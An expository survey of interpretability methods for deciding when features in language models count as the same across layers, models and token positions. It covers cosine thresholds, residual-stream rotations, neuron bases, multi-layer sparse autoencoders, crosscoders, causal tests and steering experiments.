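Labels are also noisy evidence about content. Balcells and colleagues traced a chain of six latents through the first six layers of GPT-2 small, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between neighbouring latents. GPT-3.5 had labelled one of them 'instances of the word "panic"' and another "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis". Someone relying on the labels would probably have counted several features, although the firing patterns suggest there is only one.

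A label may also describe when a unit is active but not what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes the word "John" to the answer in two unrelated cases, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description does not mention John. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* makes a related argument about whether a unit has a single meaning. A short description, a coherent set of inputs and a single causal role are related criteria, but a unit can meet one and fail another, and some of them give only inconclusive evidence.

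### A feature that turns

Suppose a feature is active on the same tokens, with the same strength, at layers 10, 15 and 20. Its direction rotates within a plane, from 0 degrees at layer 10 to 40 degrees at layer 15 and 80 degrees at layer 20. A researcher counts two directions as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7.

| Layers | Angle between directions | Cosine | Same at a threshold of 0.7? |
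|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 15 | 40° | 0.77 | Yes |
| 15 and 20 | 40° | 0.77 | Yes |
| 10 and 20 | 80° | 0.17 | No |

There is one feature under the firing criterion, since the activations are identical. The causal criterion depends on which later components use the feature. A component that reads only along 0 degrees receives 100% of the signal at layer 10, 77% at layer 15 and 17% at layer 20. If it needs at least half the signal to respond, it responds to the feature at layers 10 and 15 but not at layer 20. Components that read along 80 degrees would receive the full signal at layer 20. Under the geometric criterion, the feature is the same if all the other directions in the layer turn by the same angle, and changed if they stay where they are. Lineage depends on whether the model computes each version from the one before.

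The percentages hold only if the feature's contribution keeps the same length, say 10 units. It then goes from (10, 0) to (7.7, 6.4) to (1.7, 9.8), which means that later layers cancel most of the original 10 units. The model could instead leave those units in place and add others at right angles to them, giving (10, 0), (10, 8.4) and (10, 56.7). The angles and cosines would be the same, but the component reading along 0 degrees would receive the full 10 units at every layer, apart from any rescaling by normalisation. How much of a signal gets through therefore cannot be calculated from the cosine alone.

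Identity is transitive, so if A is the same thing as B and B is the same thing as C, then A is the same thing as C. Similarity above a threshold is not transitive, as the table shows, so it cannot by itself be identity. If A and B have a cosine of exactly t, and so do B and C, the cosine between A and C can be as low as 2t² − 1, which is −0.02 for a threshold of 0.7 and 0.81 for a threshold of 0.95. With a higher threshold, it takes more steps to reach a perpendicular direction, but five are enough even at 0.95.

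Correlations behave the same way, because a Pearson correlation is the cosine between two lists of activations after subtracting each list's average. In the panic example, the correlations between neighbours guarantee only that the correlation between the latents in the first and sixth layers is at least about 0.64, though it may be much higher.

There are several ways to obtain a consistent grouping, and each needs an extra assumption:

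- One can count everything in an unbroken chain of matches as one feature. This joins the directions at 0 and 80 degrees, and a longer chain could join opposite directions.
- One can require every pair in a group to match. Layer 15 can then go with layer 10 or with layer 20, and the cosines do not favour either.
- One can compare everything with a fixed reference direction. The grouping then depends on the choice of reference.

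Facts about the model can justify some of these choices. Evidence that each version causes the next supports using a chain. If one component reads all three layers, its direction is a reasonable reference for questions about what that component receives.

### Rotating the residual stream

The cosine has a further limitation when the two directions come from different models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at the start of a network. Applying a random invertible matrix M to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that multiply them produces an identical model with completely different axes.

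For a transformer, the matrix has to be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Let Q be such a matrix, so that QᵀQ leaves every vector unchanged. Call the MLP's first matrix W₁, its second W₂ and its nonlinear function σ. Replace h with Qh, W₁ with W₁Qᵀ and W₂ with QW₂. The state after the MLP is then

Qh + QW₂ σ(W₁QᵀQh) = Q(h + W₂ σ(W₁h))

This is the old result, rotated. The nonlinear function receives the same numbers as before. Attention also reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices, so the same replacement works there. If the embeddings and the final output matrix change to match, the two models give the same output for every input.

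Rotating the two-dimensional state h = (3, 4) and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3) and (−0.8, 0.6). The state's component along the direction is still 5, since 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5, but the cosine between v and its rotated counterpart is 0. A researcher comparing the original and rotated models by direction would therefore find no match, even though firing pattern, causal role and distances to other states would all match perfectly.

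Directions in unrelated models can't be compared until someone fixes a map between the two residual streams. Raw directions therefore can't be the vehicle types Shea wanted, because those had to apply to other networks trained on the same task. Sweeney proves that the models' input-output behaviour cannot determine the map. Suppose a rule derives a map from model A to model B using only this behaviour. If we replace B with a copy of B with a rotated residual stream, the rule must give the same map, because the copy behaves identically. But the correct map to the copy includes the extra rotation, so the rule gives the wrong map in at least one of the two cases. Researchers must use internal evidence instead, usually the activations of both models on the same text.

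McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine Pythia-70m models trained from different random initial weights. For most SAE latents in one model, another model's SAE had a latent with a very similar decoder direction, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 at intermediate layers. But when McCann applied one model's SAE to another's activations, the average correlation of the latents' firing patterns was at most 0.08. After a rotation fitted to the activations, the correlation rose to between 0.25 and 0.44.

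The direction and firing criteria clearly disagree here, but the high cosines are puzzling. McCann concludes that the models differ by an essentially random rotation, which in 512 dimensions would leave corresponding directions with cosines near 0. SAEs that started from the same random directions and moved little during training could produce this pattern, in which case the cosines would reflect how the SAEs were trained more than how the models are related.

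### Normalisation and skip connections

The derivation left out the normalisation step before each part of a layer. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. The root mean square depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation does not change. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this fact to rotate language models before storing their numbers at lower precision. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each entry by its own learned number, called a gain, and a rotation would mix entries that have different gains. Moving the gains into the matrices that come next avoids this problem without changing what the model computes.

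LayerNorm, which older models use, also subtracts the average of the entries. This removes the vector's component along the direction in which all entries are equal, so it matters whether one rotates before or after the subtraction. Subtracting the average turns (3, 4) into (−0.5, 0.5), and a 90-degree rotation turns that into (−0.5, −0.5). Rotating first gives (−4, 3), and subtracting the average then gives (−3.5, 3.5), which points in a different direction. *KroQuant* (2026) reports a numerical check with a random rotation in 64 dimensions. The results of rotating before and after RMSNorm differed by at most 0.0000017, while for LayerNorm the difference reached 0.92. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes a remedy for this too, which is to move the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices and replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm.

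Far fewer changes of axes are possible without these rewritings. Sweeney shows that if a model keeps its gains in place, its entries can generally change order and sign under RMSNorm. Under LayerNorm, they can change order, but their signs can only flip together. Even so, entry 17 in one model can correspond to minus entry 203 in another.

These results concern what the architecture permits, but training may still favour some axes. Caples and Neuhaus note in a post that some entries of real residual streams are much larger than others, which the rotation argument gives no reason to expect. One hypothesis is that this is caused by Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each parameter. But unusually large entries do not show which entry in one model corresponds to which in another.

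Within a single model, the skip connections carry the residual stream past each layer unchanged, which provides a map between layers. If one rotated the stream only from layer 15 onwards, layer 15 would write its output in the new axes, but the skip connection would deliver the old state in the old axes, and their sum would be wrong. The embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must therefore share one rotation, as *ARO* (2026) explains. Such a rotation leaves the cosine between a direction at layer 10 and a direction at layer 20 unchanged.

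This favours the identity map, which compares entry 1 with entry 1, entry 2 with entry 2 and so on, because a contribution that later layers leave untouched keeps the same entries. The model may still use different directions for the same content, since a layer can read information along one direction and write it along another. In architectures that mix several residual streams, such as DeepSeek-V4's, the map has to include the mixing matrices.

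### Neurons as re-identifiable vehicles

The neurons inside an MLP do not have this freedom, because each one applies the nonlinear function to its own input. If two neurons receive (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 90 degrees first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. One can reorder the neurons if their weights move with them, but cannot in general replace them with mixtures of each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls such a set of axes a privileged basis.

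A neuron has an address, such as neuron 2,760 of layer 28 (the "John" neuron). The model uses the same weights for it at every token position, so its activations across a text are occurrences of one type. It also always writes along the same direction, because it adds its activation times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. In a fine-tuned copy of the model, the neuron at that address developed from the original one. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) relies on this shared origin when it compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its base version to find the neurons behind hidden behaviours. The address can't be used to match neurons across layers, since neuron 2,760 of layer 27 is a different neuron, or between separately trained models, since their numbering is arbitrary.

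For years, most researchers preferred SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Work in 2026 has challenged this view. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. (A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two sides can do different things.) Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as "one thing".

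A companion study in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested another Qwen model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations it examined to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text. The sparsity result may not apply in the same way to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same limit on the loss and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons at each token but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

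The November study by Shone and Dunlap, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons output as well as what makes them fire. They switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which directly supports using the identity map between those layers. But in August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), also at Anthropic, still treated each neuron as contributing to several features, depending on context, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

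This dispute is mainly about content. An address lets us find a neuron again just as easily whether it has one function or five unrelated ones, and even in a network with random weights, where it represents nothing. We can use the address to determine whether two activations belong to the same part of the model. To tell whether that part is a vehicle, and what it represents, we need the evidence about firing and effects that the 2026 studies provide.

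The address also doesn't settle the question for contents that many neurons carry together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If forty neurons in layers 5 to 10 add to a sadness direction, and thirty others in layers 11 to 20 remove part of it and add more, we can identify all seventy exactly, but we would still need one of the five criteria to decide whether the model has the same representation of sadness at layers 10 and 20.

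## Tracking a feature from layer to layer

A neuron belongs to a single layer, so researchers cannot use its address to show that a feature persists from one layer to the next. They rely instead on directions, firing patterns or causal tests. These methods often give conflicting results, partly because the same direction can appear at two layers for different reasons.

### Carried forward, rewritten or reused

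If a state measures the same along a direction at layers 10 and 20, the skip connections may have carried the same contribution forward, the model may have erased and rewritten it, or the model may have reused the direction for something else. As an example of reuse, suppose a state extends 3 units along a sadness direction at layer 10. Layer 14 could remove those units, and layer 18 could write 3 new ones along the same direction because the text is in French.

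A researcher can recognise a carried contribution by recording what each attention block and MLP adds along the direction. If the model carried the 3 units forward, the additions between the two layers are all close to zero. Otherwise the record shows −3 at layer 14 and +3 at layer 18. To find out whether layer 18 restored the sadness signal or reused the direction, the researcher has to vary the text. A sad text in English gives 3 units at layer 20 if layer 18 responds to sadness, and none if it responds to French.

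The number of vehicles also depends on the signal's history. A carried contribution has the same direction and lineage at both layers. If layer 18 restores the signal, the direction and firing pattern are the same, but the lineage is shared only if layer 18 uses information that came from the signal at layer 10, and it might use the words of the text instead. If layer 18 reuses the direction for French, only the direction is the same.

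Later layers can erase what earlier layers contributed. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a case in GELU-4L, a small transformer with layers numbered 0 to 3. An attention head in layer 0 adds its output to the residual stream, and six of the eight heads in layer 2 write in the opposite direction. After layer 2's attention, about 12% of the original output is left. When the experimenters prevented the layer-2 heads from reading that output, 91% was left. The layer-2 heads therefore cancel the output in response to reading it.

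### How far directions move

The logit lens, an early technique for reading intermediate layers, works well only if directions stay the same until the end of the model. It takes the state h at some layer and applies the model's final step to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

softmax(U · norm(h))

Here U is the output matrix, which turns a state into a score for every possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains, this assumes that a concept at an intermediate layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found that the resulting predictions had a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. They also found that the farther apart two layers are, the less similar the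 directions along which their states vary. Their tuned lens replaces h with A h + b before the final step. Each layer has its own matrix A and offset b, trained to make the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible.

This drift occurs because each layer adds to the residual stream, and the tuned lens partly learns to predict these additions. The axes do not rotate, since the skip connections fix one set of axes for the whole model. If later layers usually turn (10, 0) into (10, 57), a matrix that makes the same change will improve the lens's predictions, even though the original 10 units stay on the same axis.

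*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* summarises work in which Gurnee and colleagues make a related criticism. When a model works through intermediate steps without writing them down, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate concepts. They attribute this to the lens's training, which rewards correlation with the output. Their Jacobian lens describes a state by how a small change in it would affect the output.

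Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured how much the directions of individual concepts change across layers. For each of 17 concepts, Henry took matched pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair expressing the concept, and defined the concept's direction at each layer as the difference between the two groups' average states. Henry then divided each model's layers into zones, each around a peak in how clearly the two groups separated, and compared the directions at the start and end of each zone. Over 493 combinations of concept and model, the average cosine was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. Estimation error alone would have given an average cosine of about 0.970.

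As in the earlier example of a feature that turns, the cosine can be this low without any erasure. If the layers in a zone leave the original difference between the two groups unchanged and add a perpendicular component 3.4 times as long, the cosine falls to about 0.28.

There are other reasons not to treat Henry's directions as one moving object. Henry estimates the direction separately at every layer and points out that this gives a series of independent readings. Henry also describes the direction as undefined or noisy before a zone begins, so an early reading may reflect some accidental difference between the sentences.

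Neighbouring layers seem to have a lot in common. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites a finding that models keep 72–95% of their prediction accuracy when an experimenter deletes a layer or swaps two adjacent ones. If every layer used entirely new directions, such a change would give later layers states they could hardly use.

### One dictionary for every layer

The direction criterion can be built into a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on the residual stream of every layer, treating the vector at each layer as a separate training example. Each latent therefore has one encoder direction and one decoder direction across all layers. If latent 500 is active at layers 3 and 9, the SAE has detected the same direction at both.

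Because the residual stream preserves information, Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to switch on at some layer and then stay on. The states of adjacent layers were indeed similar, especially in larger models. Across 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers. But at a single token, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed from token to token.

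To measure this, they calculated how each latent's activation at a token was distributed over the layers. If zⱼ(ℓ, t) is the activation of latent j at layer ℓ and token t, the share that belongs to layer ℓ is

P(ℓ | t, j) = zⱼ(ℓ, t) / (zⱼ(1, t) + zⱼ(2, t) + … + zⱼ(L, t))

The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent is active at only one layer for that token. For example, suppose latent A is active only at layer 4 for one token and only at layer 8 for another. Its variance is 0 at each token, but 4 when the two tokens are pooled. If latent B is equally active at layers 4 to 8 for both tokens, its variance is 2 whether or not they are pooled. Most real latents were more like latent A, although Lawson and colleagues had expected them to behave like latent B. On average, a latent's variance at a single token was only about 1 to 10% of its variance over all tokens. The variance over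 all tokens is therefore about 10 to 100 times as large, and the abstract gives the upper figure, two orders of magnitude.

On the direction criterion, latent A is one vehicle that occurs at different layers. But its occurrence at layer 4 for one token did not persist to layer 8, and its activity at layer 8 for another token is not evidence that it did. A heat map that pools many tokens can make such a latent look persistent even if it never lasts more than one layer for any single token.

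A contribution stays in the stream unless something cancels it, so it is puzzling that latents switch off. The contribution could have been erased, or the SAE could fail to detect it even though it is still there. Lawson and colleagues allowed 32 latents to be active at each layer and token, and rescaled every state to a standard size before encoding it. They also confirmed that states get longer from layer to layer. If a state grows from 10 units to 40, a constant contribution of 3 units falls from 30% of its length to 7.5%, and 32 other latents may then have higher activations. Measuring the contribution directly, as in the sadness example, would distinguish between the two explanations.

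Another possibility is that features persist but their directions change, so that different latents detect them at different layers. Lawson and colleagues tested this on three small Pythia models. They used the tuned lens's matrices to translate each layer's states into something closer to the final layer's directions, applied the SAE, and then reversed the translation. They expected this to make latents active at more layers.

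The tuned lens gave mixed results. Activity was somewhat more spread out at single tokens but less so when tokens were pooled. The average variance of a latent fell from 54–88% of the variance over all latents to 37–41%. The overall pattern remained, which counts against the idea that latents switch off mainly because directions change. The test is not decisive, because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final predictions and may not align the directions that correspond to the same feature.

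### Matching latents in separate dictionaries

Researchers can also apply the direction criterion to ordinary SAEs. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, did this for Gemma 2 2B. They started with a latent at the output of a layer and looked for the latent with the most similar decoder direction in each of three other places: the residual stream before the layer, the output of the layer's attention and the output of its MLP. The three cosines suggest where the latent came from:

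| Match in the earlier residual stream | Match in attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | "Translated", meaning passed on from the previous layer |
| High | High | "Processed" by attention or the MLP |
| Low | High | "Newborn" in this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained by the cosines |

Repeating the procedure from layer to layer gives a flow graph, which traces a latent back through the model. Similarity above a threshold is not transitive, so the latents at the two ends of a long path may have little in common.

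Laptev and colleagues tested whether the matches were causal by subtracting the earlier latent's contribution and checking whether the later latent switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random choice from the five closest. In Gemma's later layers, latents increasingly had an active match in the earlier residual stream and none in the MLP or attention outputs, which suggests that these layers create fewer new features.

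Their method is less suited to finding erasure. It looks for the highest cosine, but an MLP that cancels a contribution writes in the opposite direction, giving a cosine near −1. The method also compares only the beginning and end of a layer. If attention removes a contribution and the MLP in the same layer restores it, the earlier residual stream and the MLP output both contain a close match, so the latent counts as processed. The latent would get the same label if the MLP had only strengthened a contribution that was already there.

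The number of matches varies greatly between studies. According to Laptev and colleagues, Balagansky and colleagues found in 2024 that most residual-stream features change little from layer to layer. But *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a study of models trained on single-cell data, compared decoder directions and found a match in the adjacent layer for only 2–3% of latents. The studies used different models and SAEs, so their results do not contradict each other, but they show that a rate of persistence typical of one model cannot be assumed for another.

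Comparing firing patterns gives a different result again. When Balcells and colleagues matched latents by correlation, more than half of those at each layer of GPT-2 small had no match above the threshold in the neighbouring layer, and in later layers this rose to 80%. The next layer's SAE might have failed to learn a feature that was still present, so they examined the part of that layer's state that the SAE did not reconstruct. They found no sign of the missing features there, and suggest that such features may have split or merged with others.

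### Crosscoders

A crosscoder makes the firing criterion part of the dictionary itself. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method in a note that they described as preliminary. An SAE calculates its latents' activations from the state at one layer. A crosscoder adds up evidence from all the layers before deciding how active each latent is. If h₁ to h_L are the states at one token position after each of L layers, the activations are

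z = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + … + E_L h_L + b)

The crosscoder then uses these activations to reconstruct every layer, with a different decoder matrix for each:

ĥ_ℓ = D_ℓ z + c_ℓ

Here c_ℓ is an offset for layer ℓ. Latent i has one activation, zᵢ, but a separate decoder direction in each layer, namely column i of D_ℓ. If nᵢ(ℓ) is the length of that column, training minimises

|h₁ − ĥ₁|² + … + |h_L − ĥ_L|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ (nᵢ(1) + nᵢ(2) + … + nᵢ(L))

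The penalty adds up the lengths of a latent's decoder columns. A latent with columns of length 1 in four layers is penalised as much as four separate latents with the same activation in four ordinary SAEs, so the losses of the two methods are comparable. Treating the four columns as a single long vector would give a length of only 2, which would favour latents that cover many layers.

Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Yun and colleagues, who fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a model. For Yun and colleagues, a feature was the same at two layers if it had the same direction. In a crosscoder it is the same if it is active on the same data, and its direction can change freely. (The method can also compare two models, with one decoder for each.)

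In the note's example, features 1 and 2 are present at five consecutive layers. The MLPs of the third and fourth layers combine them to form feature 3, which is therefore present at the last three layers. Ordinary SAEs would ideally find features 1 and 2 five times each and feature 3 three times, making 13 latents, whereas an ideal crosscoder would find three. Most of the causal arrows between the 13 latents would only show that a feature had persisted, which is why some circuit diagrams merge them.

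Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 ordinary SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which shows that different layers contain a lot of correlated structure. But at large scales it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. Most of its latents had their longest decoder column at one layer and shorter ones before and after it, though many still had fairly long columns at most or all layers.

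Lindsey and colleagues found that the decoder directions of most latents were much more similar across layers than chance would predict (a cosine near 0), but that they drifted substantially, even across layers where the decoder columns remained long. Some latents kept a fairly stable direction, while others lasted throughout the model with a rapidly changing one. They concluded that the skip connections do not just passively relay these features, which would have kept the cosines near 1.

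A further experiment compared the residual stream before an MLP with the MLP's output. Many latents contributed to both, but their directions in each were only weakly related on average. Lindsey and colleagues infer that MLPs pass on many features in a different direction but otherwise unchanged. This would produce drift even if the original contribution stayed in the stream.

But the firing criterion can also merge states that we might want to distinguish. Suppose a model detects panic at layer 10 and, whenever it does, prepares at layer 15 to write about an emergency. The two states are active on exactly the same tokens, so a crosscoder can describe both with one latent. The latent's decoder direction would then change between layers because the content changed, but we couldn't tell this from the firing pattern alone.

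A crosscoder also gives each latent a fixed profile across the layers. The latent's activation scales all its decoder columns together, so the same latent cannot be active at layer 4 for one token and at layer 8 for another. Lawson and colleagues found many latents that were active at different layers for different tokens, and a crosscoder would have to represent each of them with several latents or an average profile. They had tried joining the states of all layers into one long vector, but gave this up because they could not then plot a feature's activation layer by layer.

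The layers that the encoder can read also matter. Barez and colleagues distinguish acausal crosscoders, which can use every layer, from causal ones, which cannot use later layers to describe earlier ones. In an acausal crosscoder, a latent that helps to reconstruct layer 5 may activate because of something the model computes at layer 15. Its role in the reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that layer 5 already represents the same thing.

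### Which layers a crosscoder latent depends on

Long decoder columns at many layers suggest that a latent spans those layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested this inference on crosscoders trained on eight middle layers of four models, including Pythia-410M and Gemma 2 2B. They used two measures. Norm coherence adds up the lengths of a latent's decoder columns and divides by the longest:

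(nᵢ(1) + nᵢ(2) + … + nᵢ(8)) / max nᵢ(ℓ)

It is 1 if only one layer's column has nonzero length, and 8 if all the columns are equally long. To calculate functional coherence, they set one layer's states to zero in the crosscoder's input and measured the relative change in the latent's activation. They did this for each layer in turn, then divided the sum of the eight changes by the largest. Suppose removing one layer reduces a latent's activation by 80%, removing a second by 60%, and removing a third by 20%, while removing any of the other five has no effect. The latent's functional coherence is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2)/0.8 = 2.

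For the standard crosscoder on Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7, but functional coherence was about 2. This means the latents helped reconstruct nearly all eight layers, but their activations depended mainly on one or two.

This is a good reason not to use decoder lengths as evidence that a latent draws on many layers, but it does not show that the features themselves are confined to two layers. If a model carried a feature unchanged through all eight layers, an encoder could detect it by reading only one, and functional coherence would be 1 even though the feature was present in all eight. The measure shows which layers the crosscoder draws on, and a researcher would still have to examine the others to find out what they contain.

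Demou and colleagues propose two changes to make latents depend on more layers. In a standard crosscoder, the weights for each layer are independent of those for the others. An fmxcoder builds them from shared parts. The encoder weight that connects entry j of the residual stream at layer ℓ to latent i is

trace(Aⱼ Bᵢ C_ℓ)

where A, B and C are sets of small matrices and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. Every latent uses the same matrix C_ℓ for layer ℓ, so what the crosscoder learns about a layer from one latent affects the others. The decoder has the same structure.

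The other change is to hide layers at random during training. At each token, each layer's state has, for example, a 5% chance of being replaced with zeros in the encoder's input, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight layers. At that rate, about a third of tokens have at least one layer hidden. A latent that depends on a single layer fails whenever that layer is hidden.

Together, the changes roughly doubled functional coherence and reduced reconstruction error by 25–50% compared with standard crosscoders. GPT-4o-mini judged that between 1,195 and 3,319 latents per model were activated by texts with a shared meaning, compared with 128 to 405 in the standard crosscoders. In Gemma 2 2B, the latents that depended on many layers included one for US states and cities and one for words of negative feeling. Those that depended on one layer included detectors for digits and closing brackets.

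The classification results give less support to the idea that depending on more layers makes a latent better. Demou and colleagues tested how well latents could identify properties such as a text's topic or language. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of actual cases detected.

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Shared weights only | Shared weights and hidden layers |
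|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Sharing weights alone gave the highest scores for all four models but did not increase functional coherence. Hiding layers as well increased functional coherence but lowered the scores by 5 to 9 points. Good detectors therefore need not depend on many layers. Hiding layers also directly rewards the crosscoder for using redundant evidence, so high functional coherence after such training is partly a result of the training method. Such coherence shows that several layers contain information that can be used to detect the latent, but not that the model has a single vehicle in all of them.

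### When one latent causes another

None of these methods establishes that the state at one layer produces the state at the next. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for causal connections between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M. They trained separate SAEs on the residual stream after layer 7, the output of layer 8's MLP and the residual stream after layer 8. They then searched 20 million tokens for triples in which a latent from the earlier stream (the state) and a latent from the MLP's output (the update) together predicted a latent in the later stream (the target).

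A triple scored highly if the target was more active in the presence of both other latents than their separate effects would suggest. After discarding rare combinations, Droste and colleagues had 262,735 triples. For each of these, they found tokens at which the state and update latents were both active, subtracted the update latent's contribution from the MLP's output, and measured the target again. They expressed the effect in standard deviations of the target's activation:

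(average activation before − average activation after) / standard deviation

For example, if the target's average activation falls from 6 to 1 and its standard deviation is 2, the effect is 2.5. They counted an effect of at least 2 in either direction as strong, and 38,125 triples met this condition.

They then checked whether cosines between decoder directions would have revealed these connections. In 33,550 of the strong triples (88.0%), the target had a cosine below 0.7 with both the state and the update. A threshold of 0.4 would still have missed 62.1%. But among triples where the cosine between update and target was at least 0.7, 70.2% had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples.

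The evidence from a larger model, Gemma 3 4B, is weaker. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples between its layers 21 and 22 and found 12,139 strong effects. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of these and below 0.4 in 18.9%. Choosing the 30,000 triples with the highest cosines between update and target would have recovered 68.2% of the strong effects.

The percentages count triples, so a single connection between an update and a target can be counted several times with different state latents. The main test also removed only the update. In a smaller experiment, Droste and colleagues removed the state latent instead and measured the effect on the update, which was strong in 91.9% of the 4,096 pairs they selected. This suggests that the MLP often depends on the earlier state when it produces an update.

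These results show that cosines miss many causes, but not that they miss 88% of the features that persist, because causing a later feature is different from being that feature. In GPT-2 small, Balcells and colleagues found two latents at layer 1 that were almost always active when a latent for Estonia was active at layer 2. GPT-3.5 had labelled one as responding to places in the Baltic region and the other as responding mainly to place names, especially in connection with Estonia. If these two latents jointly cause the Estonia latent, neither is an earlier occurrence of it, since both are active in other contexts and presumably have other effects. We would then expect a low cosine, because the model has combined the two latents into a new feature.

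Causal links can also branch, as lineages do. One feature may affect several later features, but it cannot be identical to all of them, so a causal test of persistence would need more than a strong effect. The researcher could check that removing the earlier state weakens the later one, that the two respond to the same inputs, and that later parts of the model use them in the same way. The triples of Droste and colleagues could provide candidates for this test, particularly those where the state and the target are active on the same tokens.

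### Three latents labelled "references to coffee"

Steering might offer a simpler test, because two latents for the same thing should push the model's output in the same direction. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt searched SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found more than 150 latents whose automatic descriptions mentioned coffee. Three of them, at layers 6, 19 and 29, shared the description "references to coffee".

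The three latents fired differently on a paragraph about a café. The one at layer 29 responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin", rather than to coffee terms in general. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin".

They also strengthened each latent while the model completed the sentence "My favorite drink is". Without steering, the model wrote about margaritas and mojitos. The results depended on the steering coefficient, which sets how much the latent is strengthened:

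| Coefficient | Latent at layer 6 | Latent at layer 19 | Latent at layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cocktails, with a mention of coffee | Cocktails | Cocktails |
| 5 | Mostly the word "coffee", repeated | Fluent text about coffee | Cocktails |
| 10 | Disconnected words about coffee | Fluent text about coffee | Fluent text about coffee |
| 30 | Fragments of words and symbols | Repeated words such as "beans" and "shops" | Fluent text about coffee |

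All three latents could make the model write about coffee, even the one that responds to "coffin". So similar effects on one prompt don't show that two latents are the same. With only this prompt and a coefficient of 10, most people would probably have missed the difference between the latents at layers 19 and 29.

The different effects are not enough to show that the latents are distinct, either. A change at layer 6 passes through 25 more layers, while a change at layer 29 passes through only two. The same coefficient may also represent changes of different sizes, because latents in deeper layers tend to have higher activations. Even a direction that the model carried forward unchanged could therefore produce different text when strengthened at different layers.

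Depth cannot fully explain such differences, however. Ronge and colleagues also steered with five latents from layer 18 whose descriptions all mentioned coffee. At a coefficient of 2, three made the model write about coffee, while the other two left it writing about cocktails.

The main reason to treat the layer-29 latent as a separate vehicle is its response to "coffin". The latents at layers 6 and 19 are harder to classify. It would be reasonable to call them one persisting feature if they were active on the same tokens in a large and varied sample of text, and if removing the one at layer 6 reliably weakened the one at layer 19. Their shared description and their effects on a sentence about drinks don't show whether either condition holds.

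## The same direction at different token positions

A transformer has different weights in each layer, but within a layer it uses the same weights at every token position. As *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) explains, an attention head has one query matrix, one key matrix and one value matrix for the whole text. Sharing weights makes directions easier to compare between positions than between layers, though the same direction can still have a different function at different positions.

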